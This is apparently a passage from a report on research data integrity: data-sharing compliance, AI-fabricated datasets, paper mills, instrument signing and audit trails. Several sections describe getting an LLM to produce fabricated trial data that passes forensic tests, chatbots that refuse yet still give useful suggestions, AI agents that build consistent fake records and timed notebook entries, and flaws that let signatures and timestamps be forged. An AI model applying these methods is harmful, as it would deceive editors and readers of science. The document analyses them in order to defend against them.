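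### Promises after publication

Authors have much less reason to answer requests for data once their paper is published. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested the data behind 1,792 articles from January 2019 whose authors had stated in print that they would share it. Only 14% replied and about 7% supplied the data. Miyakawa had a similar experience with 12 of the papers that other journals had published. Ten authors did not reply, one refused, and one sent a single sample for each condition instead of six.

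More recent surveys have found little improvement. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors who had offered in clinical papers to share data on request. Of these, 137 replied and 43, or 10% of those emailed, said they could share. The abstract reports that 31% "provided access", but that percentage counts only those who replied, and they were asked only whether they would share data, without being asked to send any. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) reports better results, with 29% of requests to brain-imaging researchers producing something useful. Knowing the author personally helped. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, obtained data from authors for 144 of 600 papers (24%) published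 between 2009 and 2018.

Journals often require a statement about data instead of the data themselves. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* (2026) found that, among dental research papers in journals that require a statement, 80% offered the data "on reasonable request" and 6% linked to a repository. *Metabolomic datasets in COVID-19 research* (2026) found 114 papers that stated where their data were, but 18 of the datasets were unavailable because of broken links, wrong files or missing entries.

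David Moher of the University of Toronto, a co-author of *The data transparency crisis in research* (2026), wants journals to confirm that they can reach the data before they accept a paper. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026), he says that "data sharing is not access to data upon request". *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* now require authors to share both data and code. The gap between the 87% who answered *Anaesthesia* and the 7% who kept their published promise supports this approach, as does the fact that acceptance is the one thing a journal can withhold. The two groups are not strictly comparable, since the first were trial teams answering an editor and the second were all kinds of researchers answering strangers.

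### When AI makes the data

The checks above depend on a forger's carelessness, and AI can make up for much of it. In the best-known early test, Taloni and colleagues had GPT-4 fabricate data for a trial comparing two ways of transplanting a cornea. Wjst, a researcher who obtained the file, describes its flaws in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* The file had no missing values, which almost never happens in a real trial. Some patients' names did not match their sex, planned operations took place at weekends, and an implausible number of patients were exactly 17 years old. The last digits were unevenly distributed. Wjst found these flaws with a self-described "quick & dirty" script.

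A forger can use the same list to see what to fix. Taloni's team, which Wjst had by then joined, tried this in November 2024 with the newer GPT-4o. For *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (2025), the team first had the model produce 12 datasets for invented eye studies. Of the 304 statistical tests they ran on these, 103 (34%) showed signs of fabrication. They then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding those signs, and had it produce 12 more. This time only 14 of 304 tests (5%) showed signs of fabrication, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. The other eight still had a suspicious distribution or some other fault. An editor who ran the same tests would have caught those eight, but a forger could have run the tests first and submitted only the four that passed.

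Results for later models are mixed. *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity* (November 2026) reported a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash received summary statistics on real hip fracture patients and had to generate matching records. All three reproduced the average age almost exactly. The real patients averaged 15.9 on a score of how well they managed everyday activities at admission. Gemini matched that average, while Claude's records averaged 14.4 and GPT's only 4.9. None reproduced the relationships between the variables, such as how strongly one measurement predicts another.

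This is useful to a checker who knows how those variables relate in real patients. But the models had received no information about the relationships, so they had to guess. A forger also has an easier task than the models did, since a fake trial only has to look plausible, not match an original. *Exploratory Evaluation* did not test whether a forensic examiner would have noticed anything, and its models were not the strongest available by then.

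Some chatbots refuse to help with fraud, but their refusals are a weak barrier. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) quotes the research-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik as saying that models that did not write a fake paper still made suggestions that could help a user write one.

### Records that have to agree

A journal can make forgery harder by asking for several kinds of records from the same study. Suppose a team claims to have measured the eyesight of 200 patients before and after surgery. A table of 400 scores is easy to invent, but the journal could also ask for a dated scan of each eye, the scanner's log, the appointment list and a note on why each missing patient dropped out. These records must agree with one another. Each scan's date must match a visit in the appointment list, any corneal thickness in the table must match the scan, and a patient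 who withdrew in March can't have a reading from May.

An honest team's records agree without extra work because they all come from the same events. A forger who invents them one at a time has to keep them consistent. Five kinds of records form 10 pairs that must agree, and 20 kinds form 190. Carlisle found such a mistake in three trials by the same authors, which had some of the same participants with altered ages, heights or weights, and noticed it only when examining the three spreadsheets together.

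The advantage shrinks as AI improves. A forger can have an AI agent write a program that simulates patients, each with a medical history and a calendar, and derives the tables, logs and dropout notes from the simulation. The records agree because they share a source, as real records do. The agent can also run the published forensic tests and correct whatever fails. Images are probably the hardest part, because a patient's eye has to look like the same eye and show the right thickness at every visit. The published tests of fabricated datasets covered only tables, so they don't show how well current models can do this.

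Even a perfect simulation can't supply the records that other people would hold if the study were real. Wjst noted that the fake eye trial would have had no entry in a study registry and no backup copy to show an investigator. A forger could now produce the backup in minutes, but not an old registry entry or the hospital's own list of operations. An editor who doubts a trial can learn more by asking the hospital about ten patients than by running another test on the spreadsheet. The same principle applies to images and measurements when a signature ties each file to the instrument that made it.

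### What privacy rules out

Researchers can't publish every record. Patients may not have consented, and privacy laws differ between countries, as Archer and colleagues note. Removing names is often not enough, because an age, a rare illness and the date of an operation may together identify someone. So researchers also delete or blur such details, which makes the data harder to check. At least 33 of the 103 signs of fabrication in Taloni and colleagues' first batch came from mismatched names, weekend visits or miscalculated ages. A checker would miss most of those in a file without names or exact dates.

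Showing the records to an editor in confidence avoids part of this conflict. The teams that sent data to *Anaesthesia* gave the journal anonymised files and did not publish them, and only one of the 68 refused on ethical grounds. *Molecular Brain* has in principle required deposited data since March 2020, but it allows exceptions for confidential or commercially owned data if the authors explain the reason and the editors approve. A hospital could also compare a sample of rows with its own patient files and tell the journal only whether they match, though someone would have to pay for the staff time.

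Researchers can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. One author Miyakawa contacted refused to send images of western blots because they contained new information, and Miyakawa wondered what in such images could need to stay confidential.

### Public data and mass-produced papers

In September 2025 two editors at *PLOS Medicine*, Lumbard and Routledge (2025), described data transparency as a frontline defence against misconduct, particularly by paper mills, because shared files let outsiders look for inconsistencies (*Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*). Three months later, in the same journal, Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025) accepted that open data help to expose fraud, but warned that the datasets also supply AI tools with material for mass-produced papers (*Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*).

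Their main example is NHANES, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey. The American public health agency that runs it lets anyone download the data, and ready-made software can fetch them automatically. An author can take a common illness such as type 2 diabetes, pick one blood measurement or dietary habit, test whether the two are associated, and reuse the template for the next pair. Some pairs with no real connection will pass the usual significance threshold by chance. Depositing the raw data doesn't prevent these false findings, because the survey is genuine and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the published number.

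Similar papers have used the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates deaths and illness from different causes around the world. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that used any of 36 health datasets and projected the 2014–2022 trend forward. By 2025, the number of papers was well above the projection for nine datasets. The other datasets were not well above it or had too few papers to judge.

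| Search term | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| NHANES | 2.4 times |
| Global Burden of Disease | 3.2 times |
| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | 5.6 times |
| CDC WONDER (American death records and other health data) | 17.4 times |
| "Genomics", for comparison | 1.4 times |

Researchers published 23,005 papers based on the nine datasets in 2025, about 11,600 more than the trend predicted. Titles also became more alike. The word "association" appeared in 26% of NHANES titles in 2022 and 41% in 2025. Much of the growth came from authors in China, but papers based on TriNetX, a commercial network of patient records, increased mostly in the United States, where many were intended for conferences.

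Spick and colleagues did not read all the papers they counted, so the excess is not a count of worthless ones. Some datasets had released new material, and the figures don't distinguish paper mills from individuals who work quickly with a chatbot. But good ideas alone would hardly explain such a large, sudden rise in papers with increasingly standard titles.

Some publishers now refuse papers based on open public health datasets. Editors can easily apply this rule by checking which dataset a paper used, but it also turns away careful researchers with good questions. Researchers who see their field's main dataset lose its reputation may also become less willing to share their own data.

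Maupin and colleagues propose a middle course, modelled on UK Biobank, which holds health data on British volunteers. Researchers anywhere can apply to use the data, but they must state their question, pay a fee, sign an agreement not to identify participants, and quote their application number in every paper. Because UK Biobank publishes the approved questions, the application serves as a rough preregistration.

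The difficulty is enforcement. Maupin and colleagues checked 321 papers based on UK Biobank data and found that 7% had no valid application number and 25% had drifted substantially from the approved question. The share that drifted rose from 12% in 2021 to 28% in 2025. They chose topics known for formulaic papers, so these figures don't describe UK Biobank research as a whole. UK Biobank also approves some changes without announcing them, so some of the drift may have been approved. Maupin and colleagues want UK Biobank to publish those changes and to cancel applications whose papers stray too far.

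The counts from Spick and colleagues are another reason for caution about access controls. The number of papers using TriNetX, which requires an institutional licence, grew eightfold. Papers using a Chinese survey of retirement and an American intensive-care database, both of which screen their users, grew 2.9-fold and 2.3-fold. Papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas, which researchers can download through a public interface, became less common. An application form slows a paper mill, but once the mill has access, it can produce papers from the data as quickly as before.

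As a more radical remedy, Spick and colleagues also suggest that journals could decline to publish simple associations between two columns of a public dataset, treating them as already available because anyone can now calculate them. Editors could do this without judging whether the author was honest or used AI, but they would have to decide when an association is too simple to publish, and a paper mill could respond by adding a few more variables.

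## Signing data and images when they are captured

A laboratory instrument can sign each file on creation, so an editor can later check which instrument produced it and whether anyone has changed it. This would close a gap in raw data deposits, because a forger can invent files but would need a microscope to get a microscope's signature. The protection depends on the instrument signing only what it has captured, and at least one manufacturer has failed to ensure that.

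### From the microscope to the journal

The fullest plan for research images is in *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research* (Jones, 2024), a report funded by STM, the publishers' association. Jones drew on interviews with nine people from publishing, research, technology and microscope companies, and concluded that the technology already exists and the hard part is getting so many organisations to agree on how to use it.

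Suppose a doctoral student takes a picture of a slice of mouse brain on 12 May. In Jones's scheme, software on the microscope combines the picture with metadata about how and when the microscope took it. It then computes a hash of the combined file and signs the hash with a secret key that stays inside the microscope, where even the student can't see it. Signing the short hash instead of the whole file saves a lot of computing, because microscope files can be very large.

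The student crops the picture, brightens it and puts it in a figure. When the team submits the paper, it sends the journal the figure, the original file and the signature. The editor's software looks up the microscope's certificate, a public record that links a key to a particular instrument. It uses that key to check the signature against the original file. If they match, the file came from that microscope, and nobody has changed its picture or metadata since.

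The editor can then compare the signed details with the paper. If the authors say they took their pictures in Leeds in May, but the certificate belongs to a microscope in another city or the signed date is in August, the editor can ask about the discrepancy. Someone also has to compare the original with the printed figure and decide whether the authors have described their cropping and brightening fairly.

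Jones distinguishes two properties that such a system has to establish. Authenticity means that the image came from a particular instrument, and integrity means that nobody has altered it without saying so. An AI-generated picture lacks authenticity, while a real scan from which someone has erased a band lacks integrity. Even an image with both properties can be untruthful if the researchers are dishonest or make mistakes.

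Integrity checks will probably find a lot of undeclared editing. Every current or former researcher Jones interviewed had seen people manipulate images to some degree. Some had done it themselves as juniors, because their laboratories regarded it as normal.

Some journals already ask for original images. Jones reported in 2025 on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that Wiley's journals require uncropped versions of blots and tell authors to keep the originals for five years. PLOS asks authors to put all their original blot images in a single PDF. This is convenient for readers, but the PDF has a different hash from the scanner's files, so an editor couldn't check the scanner's signatures against it. Journals that want to use signatures will have to collect the files exactly as the instrument saved them.

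Jones thinks the method would work for any instrument that records data under controlled conditions, such as a cell sorter or a seismograph. But no manufacturer's key covers data from instruments that researchers build themselves, readings they copy from dials, or numbers they type into spreadsheets by hand.

### Who vouches for the instrument

Anyone can create a pair of keys in a second and claim that they belong to a microscope, so an editor needs reason to believe that a public key belongs to the instrument the authors name.

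The simplest arrangement is for the manufacturer to give that assurance, as the laboratory equipment company Cytiva does for two families of scanners that record gels and blots. Cytiva's *Image integrity checker* describes free software that tests a whole folder of images at once and produces a report to attach to a submission. Cytiva's certificates come installed, so users don't have to look them up. Cytiva also promotes the checker to laboratories as a way to find the original among many copies in a shared folder. This gives researchers a reason to use it even if no journal asks them to, and using it this way might have prevented some of the accidental image mix-ups that the American Society for Microbiology's journals found.

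The checker works only on images made with recent versions of Cytiva's scanner software. If every manufacturer made its own checker, a journal would need a separate program for each and would have to trust each company's claims about its own machines. Jones regards Cytiva's system as a proof of concept.

Web browsers handle a similar problem with a built-in list of organisations whose certificates they accept. Jones considered two ways to build such a trust list for instruments. One was a central database, which a learned society or a group of institutions could run. The Royal Microscopical Society already keeps a list of British microscopy facilities and their equipment, although software can't easily read it. The database's operator would have to keep track of a very large number of instruments, and an attacker would have only one target.

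Jones prefers to divide the work among many organisations, using the system behind DOIs, the permanent identifiers for papers. Universities, microscopy societies and publishers could each hold certificates for some instruments, and software would use an instrument's identifier to find its certificate. They would still have to check that each instrument exists, or a paper mill could register an imaginary microscope. Jones considered blockchains, which spread a permanent record across many computers, but rejected them because they can be slow and use a lot of energy, while ordinary certificates are cheap and well understood.

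Manufacturers have little reason to be the first to add signing. A representative of one microscope company told Jones that the firm had followed community initiatives for 10 or 15 years and "still there are no standards". The company wants clear guidelines before it spends money on development. Few instruments produce signatures, so journals can hardly require them.

### Content Credentials

Cameras and editing software are further ahead. Many support Content Credentials, an open standard for attaching a signed history to a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, develops the standard. Leica released the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the coalition's conformance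 programme, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

The history consists of signed records that the coalition calls manifests. Each must contain a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the manifest to the file. When someone uses one file to make another, the new manifest can include the old file as an "ingredient", along with its history (C2PA, 2025). A reader can then follow a picture back through several rounds of editing.

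This record of edits would fill a gap in Jones's scheme, which doesn't track an image after it leaves the instrument. An editor could see that the author had cropped the picture and adjusted its contrast, without comparing two files. But the US Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* points out that the record can show that an edit happened but not why. (The office oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research.) An author might raise the contrast to make a faint band readable or to make an inconvenient one disappear, and the record could look the same.

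Checking software reports a file as "valid" if nobody has tampered with the file or its credentials, and as "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. A journal should insist on "trusted", because a forger can sign a file with a key they generated themselves. Even a trusted signature shows only who made the statements in the credentials. C2PA says that Content Credentials do not judge whether a file's recorded history is true, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) concludes that readers should believe the content only as far as they trust the signer.

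The standard was meant for news and entertainment, and laboratories would have to adapt it. It supports TIFF, a common format for scientific images, but a signature protects only the metadata that the instrument recorded. STM's *From Image to Insight*, which announced a webinar in April 2026, noted that many integrity investigations find critical gaps in microscopy metadata. Companies that use the same format may also not share services. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* warns that the camera makers are drifting apart, with Sony, Canon and Nikon each working with a different news agency.

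### Signing on upload

In a talk in April 2026, van Rossum outlined a plan for STM that was much lighter than the one Jones had recommended. A researcher would send an image to a secure repository, which would sign it on arrival and store it. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of the project, would certify the image. The researcher would then submit the manuscript with a link, and the editor would request the signed image and compare it with the figure.

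| Design | What signs the image | Who vouches for the signer | Instruments it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytiva's checker | The scanner | Cytiva | Two families of Cytiva scanners |
| Jones's shared trust lists | The instrument | Societies, universities or publishers | Any that the maker equips or updates |
| Content Credentials | The camera or editing software | Certificate authorities on C2PA's list | Products that support the standard |
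| STM's upload scheme | The repository | The repository's operator | All of them |

The upload scheme needs nothing from manufacturers, so a laboratory with a twenty-year-old microscope can take part. But it can't show that an image is authentic. The repository has no way to distinguish a microscope image from a generated one, and will sign either. A forger could generate a picture, upload it and put it in a figure, and every technical check would pass. The editor does get a dated copy that the authors can't quietly replace, and the name of a senior scientist who has vouched for it.

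The date is more useful the sooner people upload their data. If a laboratory uploads its images every evening, a forger would have to plan a false timeline months ahead. If it uploads them the night before submission, the signature adds very little to what a journal already gets by asking for the original files. Van Rossum's outline gave no deadline for uploading.

The certificate from the principal investigator may matter more. Authors already answer for their papers, but here one person makes a specific statement about one file, which would be easier to hold against them if it were false. Under American rules, a finding of misconduct requires at least recklessness, and certifying images without looking at them might qualify. However, the head of a group of twenty rarely watches anyone use the microscope and will usually have to certify what a student has handed over. The certificate also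 won't stop a principal investigator who bought the paper from a mill.

Jones had mentioned signing data on upload only as a fallback for laboratories with older instruments, and called it less secure. In March 2025, Jones still hoped that a possible pilot would show that data could be certified at the point of collection. By the time van Rossum announced that STM was preparing a pilot, the plan had changed to signing data at the repository. There seems to have been no public announcement since then that the pilot has started.

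STM also discontinued its image integrity working group in March 2026, a month before the talk. STM's *Image Integrity Working Group* gives no reason. The group mainly dealt with software for detecting altered images, including how good such tools need to be and how to classify the problems they find, so its closure is weak evidence about STM's plans for signing. However, the group had reviewed Jones's report.

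### A camera that signed a picture it had not taken

Signing at capture has weaknesses too. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released an update for its Z6 III camera that added support for Content Credentials. The update was aimed at news organisations and others who need to show that their pictures are genuine, but Nikon confirmed a fault eight days later.

The photographer Adam Horshack found that the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode, which blends several shots into one picture, would accept a picture from a different camera and sign the result as the Z6 III's own. Over the following weeks, he got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner.

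The cryptography worked correctly. The right key had signed the right hash, and any checker would confirm that nobody had altered the file since. But the camera had signed an image that its sensor never recorded. In Jones's terms, the pug image had integrity, but its signature falsely implied authenticity.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This was responsible, but honest photographers lost the proof for their own pictures. If a microscope maker had to do the same, signed images in hundreds of published papers could suddenly lose their proof of authenticity, and editors would have to decide how to handle each one.

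The revocation also only partly took effect. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reports that a camera with a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools could look for revoked certificates but didn't by default. Horshack asked the developers of one tool to change that default. In August, almost a year later, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) noted that Nikon had still not restored the service.

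Laboratory instruments may be more exposed to this kind of failure than cameras. Microscope software routinely stitches neighbouring pictures together, merges several focal depths and reopens old files for processing, and its designers would have to decide which of these functions may produce a signed file. A key stored on the ordinary computer that often controls a microscope would also be easier to reach than one inside a camera. Unlike a website owner, who wants to keep the key safe, a dishonest researcher may want to misuse it and may have months alone with the instrument.

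*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a stronger design for cameras. A protected area of the device's processor would sign the image, and the manifest would include evidence of how the picture was made and which device produced it. An editor could then see that certified software had handled the image and that the date and location came from trusted parts of the hardware. This should make it much harder to slip in a picture from elsewhere, but most laboratories would have to buy suitable hardware.

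### Checking a signature years later

Doubts about an image often arise months or years after publication, so its signature has to remain checkable for a long time. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, independently analysed the security of Content Credentials and found that their signatures do not reliably remain checkable for that long. They regard the underlying cryptography as thoroughly tested and attribute the problem to how the standard combines its cryptographic components.

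The specifications don't require checking software to look up whether a certificate has been revoked. More than six months after Nikon's fault came to light, Adobe's checker still reported the signature on an AI image from a Z6 III as valid. Another approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, although Nikon had announced it in September. A journal and a university that used different tools could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same file.

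Dates are another weakness. A trusted timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the timestamp, so someone can replace it without the checkers detecting the change. A researcher could use this to make an image appear older or newer than it was. The standard also allows a device to leave parts of a file unprotected. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and the checker they used displayed the false location without a warning. The equivalent on a microscope would be a magnification or exposure time that anyone could edit.

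Credentials can also expire. A signed image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, though nobody had changed the file. According to C2PA, a trusted timestamp keeps credentials valid after the certificate expires, and someone can add one after signing if the certificate is still valid. This is reasonable for an archive with staff, but a busy laboratory is likely to forget to add the timestamp, and the fault with timestamps makes the remedy less reliable.

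C2PA presents its conformance programme as an independent sign that a product is secure and follows the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products, and that nobody inspects the code. They advise against relying on Content Credentials yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism and legal evidence. The coalition adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 of the specifications, in January 2026, but addressed none of the rest in version 2.4 in April.

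Journals could avoid part of this trouble by checking each signature when the manuscript arrives, keeping the original file and recording the result with their own timestamp. The manufacturer's certificate would then not need to be valid ten years later. Journals would still have to act if the manufacturer later revoked the certificate because of a fault.

### Genuine images of the wrong thing

Even a perfect signature shows only that an instrument captured what was in front of it. The Office of Research Integrity warns that someone can photograph a fake picture and pass off the photograph as original work. Sony partly addresses this with cameras that can record depth information to show that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* adds that its reports verify how a photo was made, not whether claims about what it shows are true.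 A depth check wouldn't help with a blot, which is already flat. But a microscope is probably harder to fool with a print than a camera is, because high magnification would reveal the dots of ink.

A researcher can also scan the wrong sample with a working instrument. For example, a researcher who wants to claim that a drug removes a certain protein from mouse liver could run samples from treated and untreated animals, find no difference, then run a sample that never contained the protein and label it as treated. The scanner would sign the image because it is a genuine scan of a real membrane. Jones accepts that no signing system can prevent false claims about samples, stains or antibodies. This fraud needs no AI, but it does need a laboratory and laboratory work, so it suits a desperate researcher better than a paper mill.

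Choosing the best image is much more common, and many researchers see nothing wrong with it. A senior researcher told Jones that a published blot is often one that the team "spent three months getting", and that anyone who judges a paper by its blots is "daft". A signature on that blot would be valid even though the team had selected the image. If instruments numbered their signed files in sequence, selective reporting would be easier to question, since an editor who received number 212 could ask about the other 211. On a shared instrument, though, many of the missing files could belong to other people.

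Signing is therefore most useful against people who never did an experiment. Jones calls it "an extremely effective weapon against paper mills", which seems right for mills that generate their images. A mill could respond by buying genuine images from someone with a microscope. But the certificate would identify the instrument, and the same microscope appearing in papers from a dozen unrelated hospitals would look odd. Someone would have to compare papers across journals to notice.

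### Files without a signature

Many genuine files will have no credentials. Some lose them because websites often strip metadata to save space or protect privacy, and a screenshot or re-saved copy may not carry the signed record. In March 2025 Todd Carpenter of the standards organisation NISO recommended Content Credentials to publishers in a post on The Scholarly Kitchen. Carpenter attached credentials to the post's illustration and invited readers to inspect them, but later found that the blog's software had removed them during the upload. The Office of Research Integrity advises researchers to send original, full-resolution files directly to journals and to ask whether the submission system can read the credentials. If it can't, the record ends at submission, even if every earlier step preserved it.

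Other files never had a signature. A software update could let some existing instruments sign files, but Jones expects many others to stay in use for years without this ability. If journals made signatures compulsory, they might shut out researchers at less wealthy institutions, whose work may be just as careful. Jones suggested signing on upload largely to avoid this, so STM's scheme is fairer, although it is weak against forgers.

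The Office of Research Integrity wants the research community to view missing credentials with scepticism and let them trigger further scrutiny. How much scepticism is warranted depends on how many honest teams could have supplied credentials. Suppose 100 of 10,000 manuscripts contain fabricated images, and no forger can obtain a valid signature. If only 10% of the honest teams have instruments that sign, 8,910 honest manuscripts will arrive without signatures, along with the 100 fabricated ones. About 1.1% of the unsigned manuscripts are then fabricated, hardly more than the 1% among all manuscripts, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fabrication.

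If 95% of honest teams can sign, only 495 honest manuscripts arrive unsigned. The 100 fabricated ones then make up about 17% of the unsigned group, which is enough to justify checking every unsigned manuscript. But an editor who rejected them all would mostly reject honest manuscripts, many of them from laboratories that can't afford newer equipment.

A missing signature is thus a good reason to ask questions, but not to accuse anyone. The editor can ask for the original files and, if the microscope belongs to a shared facility, ask its staff whether the team booked it on the days in question. A team that used the microscope should be able to answer such questions even if the instrument is too old to sign files. The Office of Research Integrity notes that signed files also give researchers a defence against false accusations of misconduct.

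## Lab notebooks, audit trails and records of AI use

Researchers use lab notebooks to record what a signed file of instrument data doesn't show, such as why the team repeated a run or who dropped three patients before the analysis. In regulated work they also keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who or what did each step, so that later changes are visible. Some researchers now propose similar records for the AI tools that help to analyse and write up a study.

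### What a notebook should prove

A laboratory notebook records work as it happens. Each entry gives the date, the person, the materials and the result, even if the result is disappointing. A reader should be able to trace a number in the published paper back to the day someone measured it. When records are as scattered as those behind the 1986 *Cell* paper, investigators can hardly tell a mistake from a fabrication.

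Paper notebooks have numbered pages, so a missing one leaves a gap, and researchers correct an error with a single line through it, so the old entry stays legible. In a spreadsheet, overwriting a number and saving the file usually leaves no sign of the old number. Electronic records therefore need software that keeps a history of every change.

### Audit trails in regulated trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may be sold, needs to be able to reconstruct the trials behind them. Since 1997, the regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set the conditions on which FDA accepts electronic records in place of paper ones. The central requirements are in *Controls for closed systems*, published in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR). Software must log the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes must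 not hide earlier entries. Companies must test the software, restrict it to authorised people, and keep the audit trail for at least as long as the records.

FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) explains what an audit trail should contain. If a nurse enters a blood pressure of 180 instead of 130 and corrects it the next morning, the trail must show the old and new values, who made the correction and when, and it should give the reason. FDA expects a log of every edit to a completed field, but not of every keystroke. Only administrators should be able to change the system's clock, since a wrong clock puts false dates on genuine entries.

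FDA enforces Part 11 more flexibly than its text suggests. Since 2003, the agency has said it will use enforcement discretion over some of the requirements, including the one for computer-generated audit trails. It recommends that companies use a documented risk assessment to choose between audit trails and other safeguards. Other FDA rules still require companies to keep the underlying records.

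According to the law firm Cooley's *Beware of BIMO* (2025), a contractor for the drug company Applied Therapeutics deleted some of the company's data on all 47 participants in a trial, along with the audit trails. The deletion came two days after FDA announced an inspection of one of the clinics, and the lost data included assessments used to measure the trial's main outcome. In a warning letter, FDA (2024) told the company that its inspectors could not verify the records. The agency also declined to approve the company's drug, and shareholders sued. FDA did not have to prove that anyone had falsified a score, because the company had a duty to keep the data.

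Restricting access matters as much as logging changes, because a person with administrator rights may be able to delete a result or switch off the log. In another warning letter, FDA (2026) asked a company how it would separate the staff who run laboratory tests from those with administrator rights.

An audit trail begins with the first entry, so it can't show that a nurse invented a reading. Regulated trials cover this gap with monitors, who visit clinics and compare the trial's database with the clinics' own medical records (Kennedy, 2024, *Addressing researcher fraud*). James Kennedy, who worked in regulated trials for about 15 years, recalls an FDA auditor asking, "How do you know the programmer did not change the data?" Kennedy could answer that a second person had compared a random part of the programmer's output with a copy the programmer couldn't access. The auditor wanted evidence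 that no one acting alone could have altered the data, and did not ask whether the two might have colluded.

### Why universities rarely do the same

Kennedy writes that universities usually answer the auditor's question by saying that the programmer is competent and honest. Few academic teams have anyone whose main job is to check other people's work. The principal investigator normally directs data management, often without training in it, and may also have the most to gain from a striking result. Academic discussions of data management focus on sharing data and give little attention to preventing unrecorded changes. Many trials at American academic medical centres also fall outside the FDA's rules.

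Kennedy quotes a researcher who was asked about discrepancies between datasets and replied that several versions of a spreadsheet often circulate among assistants and principal investigators as they clean the data. If that is normal, an investigator may never find out who made a particular change.

In the 1970s Kennedy and two colleagues suspected that the director of their laboratory was tampering with its electronic equipment. They secretly recorded the data at an earlier point in the circuit and compared the two sets while the director was at work. The comparison was conclusive, and the director lost the job. Kennedy thinks it should be standard practice to keep a copy of the data that the researchers can't alter, so that nobody needs to set such a trap.

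Archiving a copy of the raw data and keeping a manual log of changes cost very little, and Kennedy would expect both in all scientific research. Automatic audit trails and access controls take money and effort to set up but little to run. Trained quality-control staff and auditors are expensive, so Kennedy would reserve them for important or controversial studies. Kennedy bases this advice on regulations and long experience, and the article gives no measurements of how much fraud the controls prevent.

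### Chaining the entries together

Part 11 works partly because companies don't control who inspects them. A researcher who keeps a notebook on a laptop has no inspector and is usually also the administrator. A hash chain, in which each entry stores the hash of the previous one, still offers some protection.

Suppose a student keeps this notebook during a diet experiment. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

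| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: weighed all 40 mice | none | a41c |
| 2 | 10 March: mouse 17 looks ill, keeping it in the study | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | 17 March: weighed all 40 mice again | 7be9 | 03df |

The software computes each hash from the entry's text and the previous hash. In July the student finds that mouse 17 spoils the result, and rewrites entry 2 to say that the mouse left the study on 10 March. The hash of entry 2 is now c58e, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be9. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see that the chain breaks between entries 2 and 3.

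However, the student can repair the break by putting c58e into entry 3 and recomputing that entry's hash. Software could quickly do the same for thousands of entries. The repair changes the last hash from 03df to something else, so it can be detected only if someone outside the student's control has the original hash. If the student had obtained a trusted timestamp for 03df on 17 March, the repaired notebook would no longer match it. A timestamp on the newest hash also protects all the earlier entries.

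Anything recorded after the last timestamp can still be altered without detection. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, report this flaw in a record-keeping system they built at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither of their two automatic audits detected a one-byte change to the newest entry. They added a checkpoint to mark the end of the chain and a test that tampers with that byte. Git, the version-control software that most programmers use, also links each saved version to the previous one by its hash. Its users can rewrite the history in the same way, and outsiders will notice only if they have an earlier copy.

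### False entries in a sealed notebook

Like a timestamp, a hash chain protects invented measurements as well as real ones. Forging a notebook used to be tedious because months of convincing entries need failed runs, changes of plan and uneventful days. An AI agent can now write them in minutes, including details such as a contaminated sample or a reminder to order more feed.

Timestamps stop a forger from backdating such a notebook, but the forger can write six months of entries in advance and have a script release one each evening and get it timestamped. After six months, the notebook will have genuine timestamps for the whole period. The delay is inconvenient for someone who needs a paper next week, but not for a paper mill that is willing to wait.

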